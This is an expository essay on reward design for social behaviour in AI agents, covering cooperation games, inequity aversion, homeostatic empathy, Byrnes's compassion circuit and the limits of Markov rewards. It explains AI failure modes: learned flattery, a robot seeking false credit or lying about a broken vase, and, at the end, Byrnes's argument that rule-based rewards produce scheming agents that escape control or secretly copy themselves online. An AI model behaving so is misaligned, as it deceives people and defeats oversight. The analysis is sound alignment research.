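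When both agents gave each other's payoff a weight of 0.3, which lies between the thresholds, they both cooperated in only 1.5 per cent of rounds. This rose to 28.5 per cent at 0.4, 82.9 per cent at 0.5 and 99.7 per cent at 0.7. The rise is gradual because the agents choose with some randomness. Agents that also learned about their partner's habits and concern cooperated more near the threshold, with both cooperating in 53.0 per cent of rounds at a weight of 0.4. Learning about the partner was not enough by itself, since two such agents never settled into cooperation when they gave each other's payoff no weight. At a weight of 0.6, they both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

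Such an agent can also be exploited. A weight of 0.6 corresponds to $\lambda = 1.5$, above both thresholds, so the agent cooperates whatever its partner does. Against a selfish partner, it earned 4.99 less per round than the partner, almost the largest gap the game allows. Predicting the partner's selfishness does not protect the agent, because its weight is fixed and the partner's gains still count as a reason to cooperate.

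An agent can cooperate with less concern for its partner if it plans further ahead and the partner reciprocates. Against a player that copies the agent's previous move, an agent with a concern weight of 0.3 cooperated 47.0 per cent of the time when it considered one round and 94.7 per cent when it considered two, and its own average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. Similarly, if Ana does her share only after the robot has done its own, a robot that plans a day ahead will keep working with much less concern for her.

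### Social value orientation

Social psychologists describe how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's as a social value orientation, which they express as an angle $\varphi$. McKee and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2020. In the version that Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested, the agent's reward is

$$u_i = r_i + \alpha\,(\cos\varphi\; x_i + \sin\varphi\; \bar{x}_{\text{others}})$$

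where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, $x_i$ is a running total of its recent rewards, $\bar{x}_{\text{others}}$ is the average of the others' totals, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the social term. At 0 degrees the agent considers only itself, and at 45 degrees the social term gives both sides equal weight.

In a single round of the housework game, each total equals that round's payoff, so this reduces to the earlier rule with $\lambda = \alpha\sin\varphi/(1+\alpha\cos\varphi)$. An agent with $\alpha = 1$ and an angle of 45 degrees has a $\lambda$ of only 0.41, because its own payoff also counts outside the social term. At this angle, the agent would still skip its share when Ana works unless $\alpha$ were above about 2.8.

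The agent needs to see every other agent's rewards. With that access, agents with a social value orientation earned a total of 1,405 in a five-agent version of Cleanup, compared with 248 for agents with no social term. In a seven-agent version of Harvest, they earned 744, compared with 211. But the lowest-earning of them in Harvest averaged 3, while the lowest-earning selfish agent averaged 28. The average reward of the other agents can rise even when one of them loses nearly everything, so a robot looking after a household of four might make three people very comfortable by making the fourth worse off.

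Jaques and colleagues had encountered the same problem in 2018 with agents that added the others' total reward to their own. In Cleanup, they found no solution in which the collective score exceeded 20 and every agent earned more than zero.

### Aversion to inequality

A reward that penalizes unequal payoffs seems a natural correction. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted one from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With $N$ players,

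$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

The first penalty applies when others have more than agent $i$ and the second when they have less. Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt. Since agents in a long game collect rewards at different times, the penalties use a running total for each agent, in which older rewards count for less. Every agent must be able to see everyone's total at every step.

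In the housework game, if Ana does her share, a robot with this reward does its own when $3 > 5 - 5\beta$, or $\beta > 0.4$. If she skips, the robot gets $-5\alpha$ for working and 1 for skipping, so it skips too. Ana therefore can't exploit it as she could a robot that adds her payoff to its own. But if both skip, each gets 1, so there is no inequality to penalize and the robot has no reason to start working.

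Hughes and colleagues found that the two penalties helped in different games. In Cleanup, groups in which all five agents had the guilt penalty learned to cooperate, with two agents reliably cleaning the river. The envy penalty did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest it worked even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined the others for taking too much. In both games, delaying the penalty removed its benefit. The penalty seems to work because it arrives while an agent is overpicking, well before the apples run out.

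Cooperation through fines was very wasteful. Each fine takes a total of 51 apples' worth of reward from the two agents, and Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost a huge amount of its reward this way. Inequity-averse agents of this type had scored 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, the scores Jaques and colleagues set out to beat.

Envy can also make an agent destroy things for no gain. If Ana has 5, the robot has 3 and $\alpha$ is 1, the robot's reward is $3 - 2 = 1$. By breaking something of hers worth 2, it raises its reward to 3, although its own payoff hasn't changed. Hughes and colleagues saw this happen in a game with two separate rooms of apples. One agent had twice as many as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's uneaten apples. Agents with the envy penalty pressed it, while selfish agents never did because they gained nothing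 by it.

### Judging others by one's own reward

Rewards based on others' payoffs are hard to use in practice because other agents, such as Ana, don't broadcast their payoffs. Mohamed and colleagues try to do without this information by having each agent learn a model of its own reward from its own experience, then apply that model to what it sees happening to others. The agent thus estimates what it would have earned in the other agent's place. The estimates $\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j)$, where $f_i$ is agent $i$'s reward model and the inputs are agent $j$'s observation, action and next observation, then replace the true rewards in any of the formulas above.

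An agent can add the resulting social term to its reward, or leave its reward unchanged and use the estimates to adjust how strongly each action is reinforced. Mohamed and colleagues also tried having the agent look ahead by adding its own critic's estimate of how much the other agent's next situation is worth. Counting only past apples makes an agent that has just cleaned the river seem badly off, even though apples are about to grow for it.

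Their results in Cleanup, averaged over eight training runs, include the following.

| Social term | Others' rewards | Total | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not used | 248 | 5 |
| Average of the others | observed | 1,530 | 0 |
| Average of the others | estimated, adjusting actions | 1,286 | 83 |
| Social value orientation | observed | 1,405 | 5 |
| Social value orientation | estimated, adjusting actions | 1,205 | 84 |
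| Inequity aversion | observed | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | estimated, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

The agents that could see the others' rewards and tried to raise the average produced the most apples, but they split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. When agents combined inequity aversion with estimated rewards and look-ahead, each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. This doesn't show that estimated rewards are better than true ones, because the inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards had no look-ahead. Mohamed and colleagues think those agents were limited by judging a cleaner only by its past apples.

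The method also worked in Escape Room, where at least three of five agents must each lose 1 by pulling a lever before the others can leave and collect 10 each. Agents with estimated rewards reached the best possible total of 17, while selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. However, the same agents pulled it every time. Estimates were less reliable in the seven-agent Harvest, where the best agents using them earned 416, about twice the selfish total but well below the 744 of agents that saw true rewards. Inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards ended on $-1{,}935$, a total they could reach only by fining one another.

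Look-ahead had helped inequity aversion, but it ruined it when Mohamed and colleagues restricted each agent's view to a window around itself. Each agent was now estimating the value of others' situations in parts of the map it couldn't see, so it reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Agents that used their estimates to adjust their actions coped much better.

The estimated rewards match the true ones only if all agents find the same things rewarding. To test what happens when agents differ, the researchers made each apple worth 2 to two of the five Cleanup agents and 1 to the other three. The agents still cooperated, and their returns were more even than with true rewards. But the agents who valued apples more did not get more of them, and all five found apples rewarding.

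Ana and the robot find different things rewarding. The robot's reward model has learned from charging and smiling faces, so it would estimate that she gets nothing from reading alone in a quiet room and would get more from an evening among smiling guests. If she had asked for some peace, giving more weight to this estimate of her payoff would only make the robot more inclined to invite people over. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could start from its own reward model and correct it by watching what others choose. The robot would then have to notice that Ana keeps closing the door and infer that she likes it closed.

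## Rewards based on what another is thought to feel

A sympathy reward depends on feelings such as hunger and fear, which others have to infer, whereas the payoffs in a game are numbers that a designer chose. The simplest way to study sympathy rewards is to give each simulated agent a crude body, in which a single variable represents how well the agent is doing.

### Sharing another's hunger

Brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses a minimal version of that experiment. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to the other agent, the Partner, which cannot get food on its own. Each agent's energy is High or Low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to Low on any step without food, and Low energy stays Low until the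 agent eats. The game ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

The Possessor is a homeostat, a system that tries to keep an internal variable where it should be. Its drive $D$ measures how far off the variable is, and its reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

$$R_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1}), \qquad D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the reward, and $w$ sets how strongly the Partner's drive counts as the Possessor's own. Yoshida and Man set $w$ to 0.5 for coupled agents and 0 for the rest. Each agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when Low.

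Suppose the Possessor is High, the Partner is Low and $\beta$ is 1. If the Possessor eats, it stays High. If it passes the food, it has a 10 per cent chance of a 2.94 rise in drive, an average rise of about 0.29, so an uncoupled Possessor eats. For a coupled Possessor, passing the food also removes half of the Partner's 2.94, for a net gain of $1.47 - 0.29 = 1.18$ on that step. If both agents are Low, even a coupled Possessor does better to eat first, because eating is worth 2.94 and passing only 1.47.

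Yoshida and Man also varied whether the Possessor could observe the Partner's energy. They call this observation "cognitive empathy" and the coupling "affective empathy". Observation alone made no difference. The Possessor seldom passed food, and the games stayed short however long it trained. With coupling, the pair survived for much of the 2,000-step maximum. A coupled Possessor that could not see the Partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it. When the coupled Possessor could see the Partner's energy, it gave more of its help when the Partner was Low.

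The pattern held in a corridor where the Possessor had to fetch the food and carry it to a trapped Partner, and in an open field where both agents could move and an accident could immobilize one of them until the other fed it. This follows from the rewards. Eating is always best for an uncoupled Possessor, so knowing about the Partner's hunger gives it no reason to do anything else. As in the prisoner's dilemma, understanding the other agent does not replace caring about its outcomes. Albarracin and colleagues distinguish a third component of empathy, concern for the other's welfare, and their agents in the prisoner's dilemma had this concern without sharing any feeling.

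These Possessors learned by trial and error, without a world model. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) tested an agent that plans by predicting its own internal state. Its planner has no term for the partner's welfare, so the partner's distress affects the agent's choices only if coupling lets it disturb the agent's own state. In a one-step game, the agent switched from eating to passing at a coupling strength of about 0.91. This threshold depends heavily on the situation. For Yoshida and Man's game, the one-step calculation gives a threshold of 0.1 when only the Partner is Low and 1 when both agents are.

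In a longer task, Sanyal's coupled agents fetched food, carried it and passed it on, while agents that could only read the partner's state behaved as if they could not read it. Switching off the coupling or shuffling the partner's signal stopped the helping, but a sham intervention did not. Coupling did not guarantee a rescue when the metabolic load was high, so a coupled agent with pressing needs of its own may still let its partner starve.

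A reward for relieving distress might seem to encourage an agent to cause some. If a robot with this reward upset Ana and then comforted her, raising her drive by 1 and lowering it again on the next step, it would get a reward for the comforting. With full coupling and a discount factor of 0.9, however, the two steps are worth $-1 + 0.9 = -0.1$. In general, with $\beta = 1$, the discounted total is

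$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \cdots)$$

The agent cannot change the starting drive $D_0$, so it does best by keeping later distress low. A small penalty on every step while the distress lasted would favour the same behaviour.

### Working out feelings from expressions

In those first experiments, the Possessor received the Partner's hunger level directly from the simulation. Yoshida and Man then made the Possessor infer it. Each agent displayed an "emotional expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed, random network computed from its energy. The Possessor could see its own expression and sense its own energy, so it could train a decoder to recover energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression and used the estimated drive in place of the true one.

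In the corridor, energy falls by 0.003 per step and the game ends if it reaches $-1$, so a Partner that starts at the ideal level of 0 and never eats lasts about 333 steps. Episodes averaged 295 to 368 steps when the Possessor only observed the Partner, so these Possessors were giving it essentially no food. Coupled Possessors with a trained decoder averaged 2,147 steps. Those that could also observe the Partner averaged 2,625 steps if they observed the raw expression and 2,812 if they observed the decoded state.

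Unexpectedly, coupled Possessors also helped when the decoder was random and untrained, so an agent can be helpful without reading the other's state correctly. The Possessors averaged 1,628 steps without observation and between 1,100 and 1,200 with it, though the results varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man suspect that the effect is related to energy being continuous here, since it did not occur in the simpler game. A random decoder's output still changes with the Partner's expression, so it could have given the Possessor a crude reason to feed the Partner.

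The decoder works because every agent turns energy into expressions in the same way. Mohamed and colleagues make a similar assumption when each of their agents uses its own reward model to estimate others' rewards. If the household robot learned that a slow beep goes with its own low battery, it could not use this to interpret Ana's sighs.

Another way to get an emotional signal is to simulate the person. *RLVER* (2025) trains a language model in conversations with a simulated user. After each of the model's messages, the simulator updates a score for the user's emotional state and writes the user's next reply. The final score is the reward. The emotion is easy to measure only because a program computes it. If flattery raises the simulated user's score, the model will learn to flatter.

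The survey *Artificial Emotion* (2025) describes two difficulties with emotional rewards in general. Social emotions cannot be measured precisely, as a battery level can, and in a complex interaction it is hard to tell which action caused an emotion. A single score at the end of a long conversation leaves the second problem largely unsolved. If Ana goes to bed in a bad mood, the robot may not know whether its cooking or her phone call caused it.

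### A proposed circuit for compassion and spite

People can't directly sense each other's feelings, so the brain has to solve the grounding problem for them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, last revised May 2026), Byrnes hypothesizes that people, like the decoder, learn to recognize feelings from their own case.

Byrnes's account begins with crude innate detectors in the brainstem that respond to a human face, voice or gait. Each triggers what he calls the social attention reflex. (In earlier versions he called it a "thinking of a conspecific" flag, where a conspecific is a member of the same species.) A short-term predictor, the learned mechanism that lets a belief trigger an innate reaction, can also set off the reflex when one is only thinking about the other person.

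Interoception is the sense of what is going on in one's own body. The brain forms concepts for what it senses there, such as being tense or pleased, and another short-term predictor learns which of these concepts are active when a wired-in signal, such as the one for pleasure, is on. The predictor learns only while the person is attending to their own body. Someone absorbed in a novel may be thinking about the hero's rage while feeling only mildly annoyed, or nothing at all, and learning from such moments would make the learned link between concepts and signals less accurate.

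Suppose Zoe walks in smiling. The reflex draws the observer's attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from the observer's own body. The observer's concepts of feeling then no longer have to match what the observer feels, so they come to fit the rest of the scene instead. The observer has learned that smiling goes with pleasure, so the concept of pleasure becomes weakly active and the predictor responds. A gate lets this response through only during the reflex, so the innate circuitry can treat it as a sign of Zoe's pleasure, even though the predictor has learned only about the observer's own.

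Byrnes says this is less than empathy in the usual sense, since the observer need not imagine being Zoe or feel what she feels. The mechanism also works only for feelings. If the observer pictures Zoe looking at a saxophone, innate circuitry can't use that thought, because it has no signal for saxophones. If Byrnes is right, such a circuit could respond to Ana's warmth towards the robot, but not directly to her expectation that it will keep its promises.

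Two more signals determine how the estimate of another person's feelings affects reward. One represents the person as a friend or an enemy, which determines whether their pleasure produces positive or negative reward. The other is a brief burst of physiological arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. People may feel equally friendly towards a neighbour and a boss, but they react more strongly to the boss's mood.

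Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams and gives no equation. A simple reconstruction is a product:

$$R_{\text{social}} = g \times a \times f \times \hat e$$

Here $g$ is 1 during the social attention reflex and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is arousal, from 0 to 1. The friend-or-enemy setting $f$ runs from $-1$ for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and $\hat e$ is the other person's estimated pleasure, which is negative for displeasure. If $g = 1$, $a = 0.5$, $f = 0.8$ and $\hat e = -0.6$, the reward is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times (-0.6) = -0.24$. The observer finds the friend's distress unpleasant and so has a reason to relieve it, which is how the circuit produces compassion. If the other person is an enemy, with $f = -0.8$, the same distress yields a reward of $+0.24$, and the circuit produces spite.

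The real relationship is probably more complicated than a product. Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed. He also guesses that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as he says happens in the hypothalamus for hunger and fullness. If so, switching between them could change more than the sign of the product.

Other instincts would have to set the friend-or-enemy signal. Perhaps the signal for a person shifts towards "friend" when good things happen around them. A hungry person would come to see someone who brings them food as a friend for reasons unrelated to sympathy, and would then feel sympathy for them.

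Each factor in the product also gives the observer a way to escape the discomfort without helping. *Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail. The observer may not think about the sufferer, or may focus on something like a deformity and never see them as a person, so the gate stays shut. The observer may regard them as an enemy, which flips the sign, or as unimportant, which lowers arousal. If arousal falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the penalty in the example shrinks from 0.24 to about 0.05. The observer may also believe that the sufferer is doing fine. Because the penalty is unpleasant, people have a motive to drift into any of these states, and Byrnes thinks they do. The circuit can also produce sympathy for things that have no feelings, as when someone worries about the welfare of a teddy bear.

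### Why the same circuit would seek approval

An approval reward depends on how the agent thinks someone else feels about it. Byrnes argues that the circuit that produces sympathy rewards can also produce approval rewards, without an extra mechanism to detect what the other person is pleased about. The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face the agent or walks up and says "hey", and at those moments that person is usually thinking about the agent.

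Suppose the robot had this circuit, with a friend setting of 0.8 for Ana. In one day it glimpses her across the room ten times, with an arousal of 0.1, and she looks straight at it ten times, with an arousal of 0.8. If her pleasure is always 0.5, the glimpses give a total reward of $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ and the eye contact gives 3.2, so eight ninths of the reward comes while she is attending to the robot. The robot would therefore learn mainly to want her to be pleased when she interacts with it, and much less to want her to be pleased in general.

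This works only on average. If Ana looked up at the robot while smiling at good news on the phone, the circuit would respond as strongly as if she were pleased with the robot. The signal doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the robot's learned concepts would have to do so.

Byrnes sorts the occasions on which the circuit fires into four kinds, and gives each a name:

| | The other person is not thinking about oneself | The other person is thinking about oneself |
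|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval reward: wanting them to be pleased with oneself |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation reward: wanting to pick a fight with them |

Byrnes thinks that compassion and the desire to be liked vary fairly independently between people, even if one circuit produces both sympathy and approval rewards. He attributes this to differences in what arouses people. Someone who barely reacts to a person across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would come to care more about approval. He suggests that the reverse is common in autism, where eye contact can be so overwhelming that people avoid it and so develop a weaker drive for approval but fairly typical compassion. These explanations are conjectures. He also predicts that thrill-seekers and others with low arousal will tend to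 care more about status relative to compassion, but says he hasn't checked.

The product also implies that approval should matter most when it comes from people whose reactions seem important. Byrnes used to think that people crave the approval of those they admire, but he now puts more weight on how high the stakes feel. His nine-year-old son works hard to impress his parents but was indifferent to a four-year-old who idolized him. In June 2026, Byrnes wrote in a note added to his older essay *Valence & Liking / Admiring* that very little of it still seemed worth reading.

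Byrnes also traces norm-following to approval reward, since people who do what their friends admire can expect those friends to be pleased with them. A reader objected that this doesn't explain why anyone began punishing people who break harmless norms, because punishment wins approval only if others already take it as a sign of caring about the norm. Byrnes replied that the pattern could begin with ordinary conflicts. If two sisters want different dinners, each makes the other's evening worse and may get angry. People learn that anger signals dislike, so showing anger at liars becomes a way to advertise one's own honesty. The reply is plausible, but it depends on a mechanism for turning friends into enemies that he has not worked out in detail.

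### Pride

A person can also get some approval reward by imagining an admirer, because a predictor can open the gate when nobody is there. Byrnes equates the resulting feeling with pride. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans may put on a pair, briefly imagine their reaction, and get a little reward. Byrnes has noticed that he wants to reread one of his essays when someone important to him compliments it, and he thinks this is because he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

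Imagined approval is weak but always available. Suppose it produces an arousal of only 0.05 in the robot. Each imagined smile then gives a reward of $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.02$, so 160 of them would match the 3.2 from a day's eye contact. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may attend to how they look to others as often as 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. Nobody has measured this, but even a much smaller number could make imagined approval a large part of the total.

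The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's page *Pride* gives a different account, the advertisement-recalibration theory. Our foraging ancestors' survival depended on how much others valued them, because this affected who would help them. They therefore had to weigh an action's direct benefit against its social consequences, and the theory holds that feelings such as pride and shame estimate those consequences. On this view pride is a forecast, so it is closer to a value than to a reward. For Byrnes, pride is itself a reward, and it would continue even if admiration never led to any help. Both accounts predict that people will be proudest of what those around them admire, so evidence of this pattern cannot show which account is right.

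### Testing the hypothesis

Most of the evidence for the circuit is everyday experience, which Byrnes also used to design it. The evidence from animals is more limited. He cites a 2015 study by Márquez and colleagues in which rats chose the arm of a T-shaped maze that helped other rats. In a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, rats released other rats from restraints, but only those they felt friendly towards. A friend-or-enemy setting would produce this selectivity.

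But Byrnes points out that his circuit isn't needed to explain either study's results. Rats might make a particular squeak when they are happy, and other rats might find that squeak innately rewarding. This would take only a fixed sound detector, like the robot's smile detector. Yoshida and Man's untrained decoders are another reason not to infer much from helping alone. Byrnes also found no evidence either way on whether rats will make an effort to harm a rat they hate, beyond instinctive threats and attacks. These experiments therefore provide no evidence for the sign flip, the most distinctive part of his proposal.

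A prisoner's dilemma is a poor test for spite because defecting is already the best choice for a selfish agent. Albarracin and colleagues gave some of their agents a negative weight on the partner's payoff, so that each valued the other's losses. Both agents defected in 100.0 per cent of rounds, compared with 99.9 per cent for selfish agents. A better test would let an animal give up some food to deprive a rival, which a selfish animal would have no reason to do.

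Yoshida and Man compare their decoder to the mirror neuron system, which offers a simpler account of empathy. On this account, certain neurons in the parietal lobe are active both when people watch an emotional expression and when they imitate it. This activity spreads through the insula to the limbic system, which is also active when people have the emotion themselves. Like Byrnes's hypothesis, this explains how people could understand others' feelings through their own. But if people only shared others' feelings, an enemy's pain would be unpleasant too, so the account needs something like the friend-or-enemy setting to explain spite.

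A reader of Byrnes's essay proposed that people have an innate ability to read emotions from facial cues. The reader argued that a link through the general concept of happiness would be too loose, and that people could reward themselves all day by telling themselves their friends were happy. Byrnes answered that people cannot choose to believe this when they know it is false, although motivated reasoning sometimes leads them to believe it. He also pointed out that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That is a good argument against a system that depends on faces, but the reader had also mentioned tone of voice, which blind people can hear.

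To separate learned from innate cues, researchers could teach a rat to associate a light with its own discomfort, then switch on the same light over another rat's cage. No innate squeak detector would respond to the light. If the light simply frightened the rat, it should be equally unpleasant over a friend's cage and an enemy's. Under Byrnes's circuit, the rat should try to help only the friend.

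The most direct test would be to silence the cells behind the social attention reflex. This should eliminate an animal's reaction to another's distress but not to its own pain, much as switching off the coupling did in Sanyal's agents. But nobody has yet identified these cells, or the cells that would represent friend and enemy. Byrnes hopes that a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain, which he thinks is possible within years, will narrow the search.

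The same reader suggested that, if the hypothesis is right, a person who saw no human face for months should lose the link between others' feelings and their own, because nothing would keep it up to date. Byrnes replied that his theory makes no firm prediction here, since the brain's concepts may stay stable for decades after early childhood, so such a case may not test the theory. The hypothesis is still changing. In May 2026 he rewrote the part on attention and learning, partly to remove what he called "errors and muddled thinking".

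## What a reward for a social state must capture

If the robot's makers built a working version of Byrnes's circuit, the robot would find Ana's pleasure rewarding, especially when she was looking at the robot. But this might still not be a reward for the state "Ana trusts me". The makers can check by finding pairs of cases that they would judge differently and seeing whether the reward differs too. If the reward function's inputs are the same in both cases, the reward will be the same, and the robot will go for whichever is easier.

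### Who counts, and what the feeling is about

A reward for a social state must distinguish Ana looking miserable on the sofa from a teddy bear with a sad face. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* treats whose feelings count as a question of getting the right "moral circle". An agent that leaves people out may care about them as little as most people care about bacteria, while one that includes teddy bears will spend effort on them that it could have spent on Ana. Small errors add up. If the agent gives each toy a hundredth of the weight it gives a person, 500 sad toys in a shop window outweigh Ana five to one.

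In Byrnes's account, people's innate detectors for other people reliably lead them to care about their families and not about bacteria, with flies somewhere in between. This circle of concern can grow. Someone who thinks of bees as automatons may start caring about them because their friends do. The circle can also shrink. *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, a research review by Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues, reports that hostile emotions can promote the dehumanization of other groups. A robot whose circle of concern depended on its other feelings could therefore stop caring about someone during a quarrel.

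For an artificial agent, Byrnes would use ordinary machine-learning detectors for faces and voices, tuned to people only. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to. He says people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice, but that leaves out the harder cases where treating an animal well requires one.

The next two cases differ in what the feeling is about. Ana is humming in the kitchen, either because the robot has done the dishes or because her sister has phoned. A sympathy reward is the same in both cases. An approval reward differs between them on average, but it also gives the robot a reason to look like the cause. Byrnes's essay *Social drives 2* traces a real desire to help to the desire for approval, along with flattery, sugar-coating and jockeying for credit. If Ana's sister mended the tap, a robot with an approval reward might want to be standing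 next to it with a spanner when Ana came in, so that Ana would think the robot had mended it.

### Harm out of sight

Suppose the robot chose a cheap cleaning fluid for the stairwell. In one case, the fluid is harmless. In the other, it has made Ben, the neighbour, ill, but only after he moved to another city. The robot reads about the fluid in the news and works out what must have happened. Nobody else will ever find out, so the robot's smile detector will never pick up a frown about it.

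A reward that depends on the robot's beliefs, as the gated predictor's does, can differ between the two cases, while a reward that depends only on its sensors is the same in both. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares a person who refuses to vaporize a planet of aliens for a bubble tea with a laboratory AI that can break rules without getting caught. Both get increasingly antisocial options with no apparent downside. Training shifts the AI's desires towards those options, but the person's desires don't change because the thought of the harm is unpleasant in itself.

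The robot's designers can require only that its reward depend on what the robot has reason to believe, and that the robot not avoid finding out the truth.

### A promise and what came before it

On Friday evening Ana is away and the plants are dry. The robot promised on Monday to water them, so it has broken its word. If Ana has forgotten the conversation, the flat may look exactly the same as it would if the robot had promised nothing.

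*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that choosing better reward values cannot always close a gap like this. In the paper's setup, a designer must convey a task to a learning agent through a Markov reward function, which can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each type, there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward function can express.

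In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. With the labels changed, this becomes the task of keeping one's word. Each morning the robot tells Ana either that it will cook or that it will stay out of the kitchen, and each evening it does one or the other. She is equally happy with either plan if the robot does what it said. The reward can depend on the time of day and the robot's current action, but not on what the robot said that morning. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rewards for the two announcements, and $c$ and $d$ the rewards for cooking and staying out.

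| Robot says | Robot does | Return |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll cook" | cooks | $a + \gamma c$ |
| "I'll stay out" | stays out | $b + \gamma d$ |
| "I'll cook" | stays out | $a + \gamma d$ |
| "I'll stay out" | cooks | $b + \gamma c$ |

The two honest returns add up to $a + b + \gamma(c+d)$, and so do the two dishonest ones, so the honest policies can't both be worth more than the dishonest ones for any values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

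Watering the plants is a milder case, because only one of the four policies, promising to water them and then not doing it, is unacceptable. Abel and colleagues show that in a case like this, a Markov reward can rank the bad policy last but can't make the other three equally good. Suppose the makers subtract 1 for making a promise and 1 for leaving the plants dry. With $\gamma = 0.9$, breaking a promise is worth $-1.9$, keeping one is worth $-1$, and saying nothing and leaving the plants dry is worth $-0.9$. Watering the plants without promising to is worth 0, which makes it the best policy.

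Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is discouraging for social rules, which people can follow in many different ways. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward function expresses it in all of them. There might therefore be no single reward that works both in Ana's flat and next door. However, they give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a given finite environment or establishes that none exists.

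The standard reply is to enlarge the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis (2022)* lists five axioms that preferences must satisfy for a Markov reward to express them. Tasks like keeping one's word violate the fifth, which implies, roughly, that earlier events should not reverse which of two futures is better. A promise does reverse this, since cooking is better after "I'll cook" and staying out is better after "I'll stay out". But if the state includes what the robot said, the two cases are different states and the conflict disappears. One extra bit is enough to record the announcement. A reward of 1 for an action that matches it, and 0 otherwise, makes both honest policies worth 0.9 and both dishonest ones worth 0.

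Engineers often add this memory with a reward machine, a small diagram whose arrows carry rewards. As *RM-VLM (2026)* defines it, a labelling function turns each state of the environment into a set of true statements, and these statements move the machine from one of its own states to another. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines (2025)* gives the example of a miner who must find equipment, then platinum or gold, and then a marketplace, and who is rewarded only on reaching the marketplace. The machine's state records how far the miner has got. The agent needs this information too, so *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics (2026)* adds the machine's state to what the agent observes.

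A state machine for the promise to water the plants would need only two states, "nothing owed" and "watering owed", with a penalty of 1 if Friday ends while watering is owed. A reward of 1 for each kept promise would be a mistake, because the robot could collect it all day by making and keeping trivial promises, such as a promise to blink. But with only the penalty, the robot has no reason to make promises unless it gets something else from them, such as Ana's approval.

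So the theorem is less of an obstacle than it first seems. The labelling function is harder to build because it has to detect promises. "I'll see what I can do" may or may not be a promise, and Ana might release the robot from one with a wave of her hand. Detecting these events requires learned concepts, which brings back the grounding problem.

A longer memory also doesn't help with some goals. Suppose the makers want the robot to be as helpful as possible while deceiving Ana no more than once a year on average. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out that limits on averages can break another axiom. A plan that exceeds the limit by itself can become acceptable, and even preferable, when mixed with more honest plans. In general, no single reward can express such a goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards (2024)* examines tasks with several objectives, tasks that depend on attitudes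 to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens, such as ensuring that Ana could always have said no.

### Lying and getting caught

A robot breaks a vase and tells Ana that the cat did it. Its makers want the reward to be low because the robot lied, whether or not Ana ever finds out.

Byrnes calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world, never on the agent's thoughts. Examples include game scores and reward models trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. Such a reward can miss the difference between a lie and an honest mistake, since a robot that says "the cat did it" sounds the same whether or not it believes it.

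In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, an essay from July 2025, he argues that these rewards will eventually produce agents that scheme, meaning that they act cooperative while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm. He has in mind mainly "brain-like AGI", a future system with broad human-level abilities that learns by model-based reinforcement learning. His argument runs as follows:

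1. No overseer catches every violation, so the agent will sometimes break a rule and gain from it.
2. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently, but reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently.
3. The agent is capable enough to learn the longer rule.
4. What it learns from small violations generalizes to large ones. Secretly copying itself onto the internet, for example, would give it a powerful ally for almost any goal.

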